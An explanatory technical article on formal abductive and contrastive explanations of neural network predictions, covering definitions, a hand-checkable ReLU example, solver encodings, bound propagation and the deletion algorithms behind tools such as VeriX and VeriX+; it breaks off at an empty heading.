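# Formal abductive and contrastive explanations of neural network decisions

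## What it means for features to guarantee or flip a prediction

Formal explanations of a neural network's decision are sets of input features that come with a proof, and research deals mainly with two kinds. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. For example, someone refused a loan might learn that her income and debts guaranteed the refusal, regardless of her age and postcode. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction when only they vary. She might learn from one that a different income alone could have changed the decision.

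### Classifiers, heuristics and verifiers

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a finite number of classes. The input is a list of features, each a single value, such as the brightness of one pixel or the entry in one column of a table. A neural network computes its output in layers, where each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The predicted class is usually the one with the largest output, or, if there is only one output, it depends on whether that output exceeds a threshold. Anyone with the weights can repeat this calculation, but doing so does not reveal which features the decision depended on.

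Most methods for explaining a prediction are heuristic attributions, which select or score features by sampling, gradients or local approximation, without a proof. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), classifies many altered copies of the input and fits a simple, readable model to the results. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), gives each feature an importance value for a single prediction. Anchors looks for a set of features that makes the same class highly likely when the other features vary at random. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that matter most to the output, usually judged by gradients. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the formal alternative, Marques-Silva objects that such explanations are often logically unsound, and mentions one that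 was consistent with both a declined loan application and an approved one.

The proof in a formal explanation comes from a verifier, a program that proves a property of a network for every input in a region or finds an input that breaks it. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image of a handwritten 7. The region contains every image whose pixels differ from the original by at most a small amount, and the property is that the network's output for "7" stays above all its other outputs. A complete verifier always determines whether the property holds if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", but its proofs are still valid.

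Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron, layer by layer, for all inputs in the region. If the limits are tight enough, they prove the property. If they are too loose, the verifier returns "unknown", even when the network has the property, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains. Complete verifiers use constraint solvers or split the problem into cases, and many run bound propagation inside the search to discard cases quickly. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's 2026 competition, works this way. The competition's scoring gives some idea of what users want from a verifier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer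 loses 150.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each of which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and with a single hidden neuron h:

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

f = h + x₃ − 0.5

The class is 1 if f is above 0, and 0 otherwise. When every input is 0 or 1, the network computes the logical function "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃", an example from *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026). For values in between, the hidden neuron outputs 0 unless x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, and if x₃ is 0, the class is 1 only when that sum exceeds 1.5.

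The input to explain is (1, 0, 0). Here h = ReLU(0) = 0 and f = −0.5, so the class is 0. Why?

To make the question exact, write v for the explained input, c for its class, κ(x) for the class of an arbitrary input x, and D for the region of allowed inputs, here all points with coordinates between 0 and 1. A fixed feature keeps its value from v, and a free feature may take any value that D allows. A set of features S is a sufficient set if

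∀x ∈ D: [xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S] → κ(x) = c.

S is sufficient if every allowed input that agrees with v on the features in S gets the same class as v. The literature also calls such a set a weak abductive explanation. The set of all features is always sufficient, because only v itself agrees with v on every feature. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. Marques-Silva's survey states the definition for features with discrete values. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives it for real-valued features that range over intervals, which is the version required for this network.

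"No feature can be dropped" should mean that no proper subset of S is sufficient. If S has 100 features, it has about 10³⁰ proper subsets, but 100 checks are enough, each removing a single feature. Fixing an additional feature only shrinks the set of inputs that must keep the class, so it can never make a sufficient set insufficient. Therefore, if S is no longer sufficient after one feature is removed, it also isn't sufficient after that feature and others are removed.

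The contrastive definition has an existential quantifier where the abductive one has a universal. A set Y can change the prediction if

∃x ∈ D: [xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in Y] ∧ κ(x) ≠ c,

and it is a contrastive explanation (CXp) if no proper subset of Y can do the same. The x in this formula is a counterexample, an allowed input that keeps the fixed features and receives a different prediction. The two formulas are negations of each other once Y is the set of features outside S. So S is sufficient exactly when freeing everything else cannot change the class, and a single call to a complete verifier settles both matters, with a proof in the one case and a counterexample in the other.

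For the small network a pencil can stand in for the verifier. Raising any input never lowers f, so f is at its largest when every free feature equals 1, and it suffices to check whether that largest value is above 0. (Few real networks are so obliging.) There are eight sets to try:

| Fixed at their values in (1, 0, 0) | Free | Largest f | Is the fixed set sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.5 | no |
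| x₁ | x₂, x₃ | 1.5 | no |
| x₂ | x₁, x₃ | 0.5 | no |
| x₃ | x₁, x₂ | 0.5 | no |
| x₁, x₂ | x₃ | 0.5 | no |
| x₁, x₃ | x₂ | 0.5 | no |
| x₂, x₃ | x₁ | −0.5 | yes |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | none | −0.5 | yes |

Only two sets are sufficient, and one contains the other, so the smaller set, {x₂, x₃}, is the only abductive explanation. The class is 0 because x₂ and x₃ are both 0. Bound propagation can also prove that this set is sufficient. With x₂ = 0 and x₁ anywhere between 0 and 1, the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 0, so h is exactly 0 and f is −0.5.

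The contrastive explanations in the same table are {x₂} and {x₃}, the minimal sets of free features among the rows marked "no", where the free features can change the class. Freeing x₁ alone cannot change it. Each contrastive explanation shares an element with the abductive one. This is an instance of hitting-set duality, a general relation between the two kinds of explanation.

If {x₂} is a contrastive explanation, some value of x₂ flips the class while x₁ and x₃ stay fixed, but not every new value has to. For example, raising x₂ to 0.3 gives f = −0.2, so the class is still 0. The class flips only if x₂ exceeds 0.5.

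The network does use x₁, even though x₁ appears in neither kind of explanation above. Both definitions concern a single input, so a feature that is irrelevant to one decision may be essential to another. At the input (0, 0, 0), the class is again 0, but changing x₂ alone cannot flip it, because h stays at zero however high x₂ goes. The contrastive explanations there are {x₃} and {x₁, x₂}, and the abductive explanations are {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}.

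### Subset-minimal and smallest

"Minimal" can mean two things. An explanation is subset-minimal if no feature can be removed without it ceasing to be an explanation, and smallest if no other explanation has fewer features. Abductive and contrastive explanations are subset-minimal by definition, but not necessarily smallest. Some papers use "minimal" and "minimum" for these two properties, while others use "subset-minimal" and "cardinality-minimal".

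The same network shows the difference between subset-minimal and smallest explanations at the input (1, 1, 1), where the class is 1. Fixing x₃ = 1 guarantees this class because f is then at least 0.5. Fixing x₁ = x₂ = 1 also guarantees it, because h is then 1 and f is again at least 0.5, but fixing only one of those two features does not. So {x₃} and {x₁, x₂} are both subset-minimal abductive explanations, but only {x₃} is smallest.

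In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) measured how much smallest explanations differ in length from subset-minimal ones in practice. They trained small networks on twelve tabular data sets and tried to compute both kinds of explanation for every sample. On the nine data sets where the search for smallest explanations finished within its half-hour limit, the smallest ones were shorter on average by between 0.14 features (7.68 against 7.82, out of 9) and about 2 features (9.39 against 11.42, out of 19). On the other three, the search ran out of time, although subset-minimal explanations took less than a second each on average. This trade-off between length and computing time explains why most later work settles for subset-minimal sets. The networks had at most 32 inputs, though, so these results are weak evidence about the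 size of the gap for images.

### Where the idea came from

The word "abductive" goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce, and artificial intelligence researchers took up abduction in the early 1970s. In logic, abduction means choosing, from a given collection of hypotheses, a set that is consistent with a background theory and, together with that theory, entails an observation. To explain a classifier's prediction, we take a description of the classifier as the theory, the statements "x₁ = v₁", "x₂ = v₂" and so on as the hypotheses, and the predicted class as the observation. Any set of these hypotheses is consistent with the theory because the explained input satisfies them all, so the task is to find a minimal set of feature values that entails the class.

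In logic, an abductive explanation is a prime implicant that is true of the input being explained. An implicant of a formula is a conjunction of conditions that makes the formula true, and it is prime if no condition can be left out. When the small network's inputs are restricted to 0 and 1, the statement "the class is 0" has two prime implicants, "x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0" and "x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0". The input (1, 0, 0) satisfies only the second, which gives the abductive explanation {x₂, x₃}.

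Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, used prime implicants in this way and called them PI-explanations. They compiled each classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that one follows from feature to feature to a yes or a no, and read the explanations off the diagram. One classifier predicted the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican, it yielded 30 PI-explanations, the shortest of which had nine votes. The approach's weakness is that the diagram grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case.

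In their 2018 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues did not use the diagram. They wrote the network as a set of constraints and used a solver to check whether a set of features was sufficient for the prediction. This let them explain neural networks, but only small ones. The networks in the tabular experiments had one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. They also trained four networks on the voting data and explained the same Republican's record with three to five votes. They call this result impressive and suggest that neural networks may generalize better. But the earlier, longer explanations were for a different classifier, so the shorter lists reflect what the networks learned and are not evidence that the new method finds shorter explanations.

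Darwiche and Hirth (2020) renamed PI-explanations "sufficient reasons" in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, and the term is still common. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) uses it as another name for abductive explanations. A sufficient reason is therefore always minimal, while a sufficient set need not be. "Necessary reason" is easier to misread because its meaning differs between papers. For Darwiche and Hirth, a decision has a necessary reason only if it has exactly one sufficient reason, and the necessary reason is then that same set. At (1, 0, 0), it would be {x₂, x₃}. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), the necessary reasons for that decision would be the contrastive explanations, {x₂} and {x₃}.

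Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) added contrastive explanations to the framework in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. They drew on research into how people explain things to one another, which suggests that people tend to ask why one thing happened and not another. The formal definition is a little simpler, since it accepts a change to any other class, whereas a person usually has a particular alternative in mind. This difference disappears when there are two classes, because only one alternative exists.

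One of the paper's own examples shows how easy it is to miss an explanation by eye, even in a small decision tree. The tree uses four two-valued features to predict whether a user reads or skips an item, and it predicts that the user reads a short item in a new thread by a known author. The paper names "short and new thread" as the only abductive explanation, "by inspection" of the tree. But the tree predicts that the user reads any short item by a known author, whether or not the thread is new, so "short and known author" is also an abductive explanation.

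## Turning a network into constraints a solver can check

A set of features S is sufficient if it has no counterexample, and constraint solvers are programs that decide whether such a thing exists. A solver takes a list of constraints on some variables and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that there are none. The constraints are satisfiable in the first case and unsatisfiable in the second. To test S, we write down four groups of constraints:

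1. every feature in S has its value from the explained input;
2. every other feature lies in its allowed range;
3. each neuron's value follows from the values before it, as in the network;
4. the class differs from the original prediction c.

Any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the solver's refutation proves that S is sufficient. The first three groups of constraints entail the class c exactly when they contradict the fourth. Ignatiev and colleagues used a solver to check this entailment once for each feature, to find out whether they could free it.

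The first two groups are simple equations and inequalities. The fourth is equally simple if the network has one output and a threshold. With several outputs, it becomes an "or" constraint, which requires at least one rival output to equal or exceed the output for c. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) expresses this with one extra yes-or-no variable for each rival. Many classifiers end with a softmax layer, which turns the outputs into probabilities, but the constraints can omit it because it never changes which output is largest. In the third group, each neuron's weighted sum is a linear equation, so the only difficulty is the ReLU.

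### Encoding a ReLU

A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver accepts linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Normally it maximizes or minimizes something, but without an objective it simply looks for a solution. For a neuron with inputs x, weights a and constant b, Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, write

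a·x + b = y − s

y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, z ∈ {0, 1}

z = 1 → y ≤ 0

z = 0 → s ≤ 0.

Here y is the neuron's output and s is the negative part that the ReLU cuts off. If z = 1, then y must be 0 and the weighted sum equals −s, so the neuron is inactive. If z = 0, then s must be 0 and the output equals the weighted sum, so the neuron is active. MILP solvers accept these two implications directly as indicator constraints. The implications are needed because the first line alone would let us add the same amount to both y and s.

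Now take the small network from the previous section and its input (1, 0, 0), which has class 0. To test whether {x₂, x₃} is sufficient, the constraints are

x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0, 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1

x₁ + x₂ − 1 = h − s

h ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, z ∈ {0, 1}

z = 1 → h ≤ 0

z = 0 → s ≤ 0

f = h + x₃ − 0.5

f > 0.

Since x₃ is 0, the last two lines require h to exceed 0.5. Suppose z = 1. Then h is 0, which is too small. Suppose instead that z = 0. Then s is 0 and h equals x₁ − 1, which is at most 0, so h is again too small. There is no third case, so the constraints are unsatisfiable and {x₂, x₃} is sufficient. (MILP solvers don't take strict inequalities, so in practice one asks for f ≥ 0. Here that changes nothing.)

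If we instead fix x₁ and x₃ and free x₂, the case z = 0 gives h = x₂, and x₂ = 1 satisfies every constraint. The solver would return (1, 1, 0), which is a real counterexample. Without the indicator constraints, it could also return false counterexamples. In the original query, for example, it could set x₁ = 1 and h = s = 1, which makes f = 0.5, although the network computes h = 0 for that input.

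One ReLU gives two cases, and n of them can give 2ⁿ. A MILP solver tries to avoid checking most of these. It first lets each z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear problem that it can solve quickly. If this relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise the solver picks a z with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in another, and repeats the procedure in each.

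### Why each neuron needs limits

How much the relaxed problem can rule out depends on how the solver expresses the implications as inequalities. Suppose we know that a neuron's weighted sum always lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it. Then two linear inequalities can replace the two implications:

y ≤ u(1 − z)

s ≤ −l·z.

With z = 1, the first inequality forces y to 0, while the second lets s be as large as −l, which doesn't restrict s because the sum never falls below l. With z = 0, the second inequality forces s to 0 and the first doesn't restrict y. This is called the big-M encoding, after the usual letter for the large constant, and *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes it as the most widely used formulation for ReLUs. Ignatiev and colleagues chose indicator constraints because they don't require limits in advance.

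Any sufficiently large constants make the encoding correct, but needlessly large ones slow the solver because they allow y and s a wider range of values than necessary when z is fractional. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured this effect on a network that classifies handwritten digits. When they replaced l and u with a single constant, the larger of the two in absolute value, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds.

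Interval bound propagation finds limits with the least computation, using only arithmetic on ranges. The sum of two ranges runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Multiplying by a positive weight scales both ends, and multiplying by a negative one also swaps them. A ReLU replaces any negative end with 0.

An example from *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* has two features, p between 0 and 0.7 and q between 0.2 and 0.5. The hidden neurons are ReLU(p + q) and ReLU(p − q), and the two outputs are their sum and their difference. At p = 0.7 and q = 0.2, the outputs are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts the first class. If p stays fixed and q is free to take any value in its range, the hidden neurons lie in [0.9, 1.2] and [0.2, 0.5], so the first output lies in [1.1, 1.7] and the second in [0.4, 1.0]. Since 1.1 is greater than 1.0, the prediction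 never changes, and q can be freed without calling a solver.

The ranges are valid but not exact. When p is 0.7, the first output is (0.7 + q) + (0.7 − q), which is 1.4 whatever q is, but the method gave [1.1, 1.7]. It treats the two hidden neurons as if they could vary independently, so q doesn't cancel out. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. Fischetti and Jo computed tighter limits by using the MILP solver to maximize y and s for each neuron, with only the earlier layers in the model. They tested this by searching for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify a digit. For their largest network, with 70 hidden neurons, the solver finished 67% of the searches within five minutes, compared with 7% when it used its own limits.

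Limits can also make the z variable unnecessary. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active and y equals the weighted sum. If u is at most 0, the neuron is always inactive and y is 0. Such neurons are called stable, and only unstable neurons need a binary variable, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains. In the small network, h is stable once x₂ is fixed at 0, so its constraints reduce to h = 0 and the solver has no cases left to try.

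Because of this, the number of neurons is a poor predictor of difficulty. One of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 48,064 ReLUs, but on average only about 312 were unstable. They also compared two networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently. The first had 121 unstable neurons on average and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the second had 546 and took 136 seconds. These cases were unusually favorable because the networks were trained for robustness and no pixel could change by more than a tenth of its range. In many explanation queries, a free feature may take any value, which leaves many more neurons unstable.

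### Other solvers and other encodings

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers take formulas that combine "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. A ReLU can be written as an if-then-else formula in which the output equals the weighted sum if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. One part of the solver chooses a branch for each ReLU, and another checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution, usually with the simplex method. In the worst case, the solver must check 2ⁿ combinations of branches for n ReLUs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report that general SMT solvers come close to this worst case in practice.

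Katz and colleagues' own solver, Reluplex, splits a ReLU into its two cases only if it has to. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. The simplex method repairs variables that lie outside their limits, one at a time, and Reluplex repairs mismatched ReLU pairs in the same way. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of 45 collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs, when earlier dedicated tools could handle 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

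Tjeng and colleagues reported that their MILP verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that alters how a network classifies a digit. They took the Reluplex times from another paper, so part of the difference may come from the hardware. The two approaches have since become more similar. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu et al., 2024) describes the search used by Marabou, Reluplex's successor. At every new step, Marabou recomputes the limits on the neurons' values, using methods that range from intervals to MILP, and immediately uses the results to narrow the remaining search.

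Plain satisfiability (SAT) solvers handle only true-or-false variables, but they handle a great many of them. Marques-Silva writes that they routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. They suit binarized networks, whose weights and neuron values are all +1 or −1. A neuron in such a network just counts how many of its inputs match the signs of their weights and compares the count with a threshold. Suppose a neuron o has three inputs and needs at least two matches, and let p, q and r stand for "this input matches". Three clauses ensure that o is true only when it should be:

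(not o, or p, or q), (not o, or p, or r), (not o, or q, or r).

Three more ensure that o is true whenever two inputs match:

(o, or not p, or not q), (o, or not p, or not r), (o, or not q, or not r).

Neurons with more inputs need auxiliary variables to keep the count. The encoding is exact, but it applies only to networks trained in this form, and the features must also be discrete.

Compilation does the slow work once, by turning the whole classifier into a decision diagram before anyone asks for an explanation. Shih and colleagues did this for Bayesian networks. For inputs of 0 and 1, the small network becomes a diagram with three nodes. The first tests x₃, where 1 gives class 1 and 0 leads to a test of x₁. There, 0 gives class 0 and 1 leads to a test of x₂, where 0 gives class 0 and 1 gives class 1. To check whether {x₂, x₃} is sufficient at the input (1, 0, 0), we fix both at 0 and follow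 both branches at x₁. Both end in class 0, so the set is sufficient. The check takes time proportional to the size of the diagram and doesn't require a solver.

The diagram can be very large, depending on the order in which it tests the variables. Consider the function "(a₁ and b₁) or (a₂ and b₂) or …" with n pairs. If the diagram tests all the a's first, it must then record which of them were 1, which takes about 2ⁿ nodes, or more than a million for 20 pairs. Testing each a next to its own b takes only 2n nodes. But a good order is not this obvious for a trained network, and for some functions every order leads to an exponentially large diagram.

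### The first experiment on neural networks

Ignatiev and colleagues also compared MILP and SMT solvers on a laptop in their 2018 experiment on tabular data. The data sets had 9 to 32 features, and the networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The MILP solver was CPLEX, a commercial program. For SMT they report only Yices2, the fastest of four solvers in preliminary tests. The time limit was half an hour for all the samples in a data set, which numbered between 164 and 691.

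For subset-minimal explanations, the MILP solver CPLEX finished all twelve data sets and the SMT solver Yices2 finished eleven. The average time per explanation ranged from 0.06 to 0.85 seconds with MILP and from 0.04 to 5.08 seconds with SMT. SMT was faster on average on two data sets, heart-statlog and voting, although the paper concludes that MILP is consistently faster. SMT times were also far less predictable, with the slowest explanation taking about a minute, compared with under three seconds for MILP.

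The average size of the explanations ranged from 28.5% to 86.7% of the features, depending on the data set, with a mean of 60.5%, so they were not especially short. For one sample in the "australian" data, one of the 14 features was enough, while other samples needed all 14.

The solvers differed more on images. The researchers trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, in 784-pixel MNIST images. CPLEX took about 53 seconds on average to find an explanation, while no SMT solver found one within an hour. The explanations contained 64% of the pixels on average, or about 500.

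These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The paper did not test specialized verifiers such as Reluplex, because its method needs to add and remove constraints between queries without restarting, which the general-purpose solvers supported. The results therefore cover only two general-purpose solvers of the time and don't show what SMT methods can do with neural networks.

### Making the constraints easier in 2026

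*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* keeps the 2018 method but aims to reduce the MILP solver's work. Right after training, it computes tight limits for every neuron over the whole input region. To test whether a feature can be freed, it first runs interval propagation with the remaining features fixed. If the lower limit of the predicted class exceeds the upper limits of all the others, it frees the feature without calling the solver. Otherwise, it combines the new limits with the old ones, removes the binary variables of neurons that have become stable, and calls the solver. It restores the original limits before testing the next feature. The explanations are the same as those from the 2018 method.

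The paper tests networks with 3 to 8 layers and 3 to 16 neurons per layer. The time for 180 explanations fell from 3,505 seconds to 376 on the largest network for small digit images, and the time for 20 explanations fell from 9,171 seconds to 2,513 on the deepest MNIST network. But the new method was slower on 8 of the 14 networks, mostly the smaller ones. On an MNIST network with four layers of eight neurons, the time rose from 1,456 seconds to 2,444. The new method removed between 32% and 68% of the binary variables, compared with at most 23% when the limits came from the input region alone.

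The paper reports that solver time for the deepest MNIST network fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, which is hard to believe. Interval propagation can show that a feature is unnecessary but never that it is necessary, so each feature that stays in an explanation requires at least one solver call. If the explanations were anywhere near as long as those of 2018, 20 images would need thousands of calls. The total times are a safer basis for comparison, and they suggest that propagation and rewriting the constraints now take the most time.

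Domain slicing also tightens the limits, by making the input region smaller. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) cuts a feature's range in half and runs the query on each half separately. Every allowed input lies in one of the halves, so the set is sufficient exactly when neither half contains a counterexample, and a counterexample in the first half makes the second query unnecessary. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is −p + 2q, where p lies between 0.2 and 0.7 and q between 0.2 and 0.5. Over the whole region the sum runs from −0.3 to 0.8, so the neuron is unstable. In the upper half of q's range, where q is at least 0.35, the sum is never negative, so the neuron no longer needs a binary variable.

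Slicing k features produces 2ᵏ subregions, so Queiroz and colleagues stopped at three features, which they picked at random. They used five of the tabular data sets from the 2018 experiment and networks with 16 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, slicing never saved time. With four, it helped on some data sets and hurt on others:

| Data set | No slicing (s) | Three features sliced (s) | Binary variables removed, before and after |
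|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6,156 | 3,867 | 1% → 23% |
| Heart-statlog | 3,318 | 1,974 | 3% → 5% |
| Glass | 218 | 171 | 1% → 2% |
| Auto | 387 | 460 | 0% → 0% |
| Hepatitis | 463 | 626 | 1% → 1.5% |

Queiroz and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the removal of binary variables. This fits the Australian data, but heart-statlog shows the largest saving, 40%, with hardly any more variables removed. On the Auto data with three hidden layers, slicing removed no variables, yet the time fell by 13% with one feature sliced, rose by 22% with two, and fell by 9% with three. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the features were chosen at random and solver times are erratic.

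Without slicing, the same set of explanations for the Australian data took 32 seconds with two hidden layers, 150 with three and 6,156 with four. Adding two layers of 16 neurons made the task about 190 times slower, so the 40% saving from slicing offsets little of the increase.

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar barrier with SMT. They trained networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer and allowed between 5 and 15 minutes per explanation. With the plain if-then-else encoding, the solver never finished on networks with more than four layers. They then had the solver start, at each ReLU, with the branch the neuron takes on the input being explained. This changes only the order of the search, so the results stay correct. In a stricter variant, they fixed some neurons to that branch and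 added the matching conditions to the explanation, which keeps it valid for the original network. Both changes let the solver handle considerably deeper networks, in tests with up to 14 hidden layers, though some variants still timed out on the deeper image networks.

Kolárik and colleagues derive the whole explanation from a single proof of unsatisfiability instead of testing the features one by one. Their method is faster partly because it computes a different kind of explanation, a formula that guarantees the class and can relate several features to one another. However, the formula can take up megabytes, and the user cannot tell from it which features could be dropped.

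## Finding one minimal sufficient set

The deletion algorithm finds an abductive explanation by starting with every feature fixed and trying to free them one at a time:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the explained input.
2. Free the next feature in some chosen order, and ask the verifier whether the features that remain fixed still guarantee the prediction.
3. If they do, leave the feature free. If there is a counterexample, fix the feature again, this time for good.
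4. After the last feature, return the features that are still fixed.

Ignatiev and colleagues used this algorithm in their 2018 experiments, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) calls it the method still typically used for neural networks. The idea is older than neural network verification. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) credit a 1991 method by Chinneck and Dravnieks for finding a minimal set of linear constraints that contradict one another. An abductive explanation is much the same, because its fixed values contradict the requirement that the network predict a different class.

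The algorithm needs three calls on the small network from the first section at the input (1, 0, 0). It frees x₁ first. With x₂ = x₃ = 0, f is −0.5 whatever x₁ is, so x₁ stays free. Next it frees x₂ as well, but (1, 1, 0) is a counterexample, so it fixes x₂ again. Finally it frees x₃ alongside x₁, but (1, 0, 1) is a counterexample, so it fixes x₃ again too. The result is {x₂, x₃}, the only abductive explanation for this input.

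One pass is enough, even though the algorithm never retests a feature after fixing it again. If the algorithm finds a counterexample when it tests feature i, that counterexample remains valid because later steps only free more features. Removing i, or any other feature, from the final explanation S would therefore leave a set that is not sufficient.

The counterexamples are worth keeping because each one shows why a particular feature has to be in the explanation. It changes only that feature and possibly some free ones. The verifier's last successful proof covers all the free features together, so with that proof and one counterexample per fixed feature, anyone can check that S is both sufficient and minimal.

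The search takes one verifier call per feature, or 784 calls for an MNIST image. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that this is particularly hard for inputs with many features, because each call requires solving an NP-complete problem.

### The order decides which explanation comes out

At the input (1, 1, 1), the small network has two abductive explanations, {x₃} and {x₁, x₂}, and the traversal order determines which one the algorithm returns. If it tries the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, it frees x₁ and x₂ and returns {x₃}. If it starts with x₃, it frees x₃ because x₁ and x₂ are still fixed at 1. It can then free neither x₁ nor x₂, so it returns {x₁, x₂}.

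Features early in the order are easy to free because almost all the others are still fixed when the algorithm tests them. By the time it reaches the last features, many others can vary, so counterexamples are easier to find. Explanations therefore tend to include features from the end of the order.

Ignatiev and colleagues showed that the explanation can depend on the order in which the program tests pixels. They used images of a 1 and a 3 and networks trained to distinguish two MNIST digits. When their program went from the top left corner to the bottom right, it freed the top part of each image and kept the bottom part, which it still needed to rule out the other digit. They concede that such an explanation, though logically correct, gives a user no reasonable hint about why the network chose that class. When they first freed the pixels far from the center, or the dark pixels, they got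 different explanations for the same images, which they suggest people may find more reasonable.

None of the explanations for the 1 followed the digit's shape exactly. Many 3s cover the area that a 1 occupies, so the explanation has to include pixels outside the 1 to rule out a 3.

### VeriX

VeriX tries to free pixels in order from least to most sensitive. To measure a pixel's sensitivity, it changes that pixel alone, runs the network, and records how far the confidence in the predicted class falls. It sets the pixel to 0 for traffic signs, but inverts it for handwritten digits because most of their background is already 0. VeriX lets each free pixel vary only within a perturbation radius ε, so its guarantee covers only images close to the original.

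Wu and colleagues tested VeriX with the verifier Marabou and a 300-second limit per call. They set ε to 5% for MNIST and 0.5% for GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs. The MNIST explanations averaged 181 pixels with the sensitivity order and 294 with a random order. On GTSRB the difference was much smaller, with averages of 357 and 384 pixels. They also tried 100 random orders on each of ten digits, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a shorter explanation.

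If the verifier runs out of time or returns "unknown", VeriX keeps the pixel fixed. The resulting set is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. When Wu and colleagues replaced Marabou with an incomplete verifier that uses only bound propagation, the average MNIST explanation grew from 181 pixels to 331, while the time fell from 175 seconds to 106.

The main weakness of VeriX is its running time. In a separate test with ε at 3%, one check on a convolutional MNIST network took about half a second on average, but a full explanation took 83 minutes. An explanation for a similar GTSRB network took about 3.6 hours. Each explanation involves hundreds of pixels, and for each pixel the verifier may have to rule out nine other classes separately.

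### VeriX+, step by step

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriX+, which keeps the deletion principle but changes the order and grouping of the tests.

VeriX+ takes ε into account when ordering the pixels. It lets each pixel vary by up to ε while keeping the others fixed, and uses bound propagation to compute a lower bound on the output for the predicted class. If the bound is high, changing that pixel alone can't lower the output much, so VeriX+ tries to free the pixels with the highest bounds first. The older sensitivity test sets a pixel to 0 or inverts it, which can be a far larger change than ε allows. A later tool, FaVeX, from *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), instead ranks features by the gap between the predicted class and the closest competing class.

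To make fewer calls, VeriX+ then tries to free features in batches. It splits the ordered list in half and uses the verifier to check whether the first half can vary all at once. If so, it checks the second half. Whenever a batch fails, it splits that batch and repeats the procedure, down to single features. Suppose there are 16 features and only the last has to stay fixed. VeriX+ can free features 1–8 but not 9–16, then 9–12 but not 13–16, then 13–14 but not 15–16, then 15 but not 16. This takes 8 calls instead of 16, and with 1,024 features it would take 20 instead of 1,024.

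With a complete verifier, this binary search returns the same explanation as testing the features one at a time, and only the number of verifier calls differs. If a whole batch can vary at once, the one-by-one method would also free every feature in it, because the fixed features would include a sufficient set at each step. If the batch fails, binary search goes through its features in the original order, with the same earlier features already free.

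VeriX+ also speeds up individual verifier calls. To prove that a digit stays a 2, the verifier has to show, one class at a time, that none of the nine other classes can overtake it. VeriX+ starts with the one that the network scores highest on the original image. If a counterexample exists, it probably belongs to one of the top few classes, and the verifier can stop as soon as it finds one. The ordering doesn't save time when the proof succeeds, because the verifier must then check all nine.

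### QuickXplain

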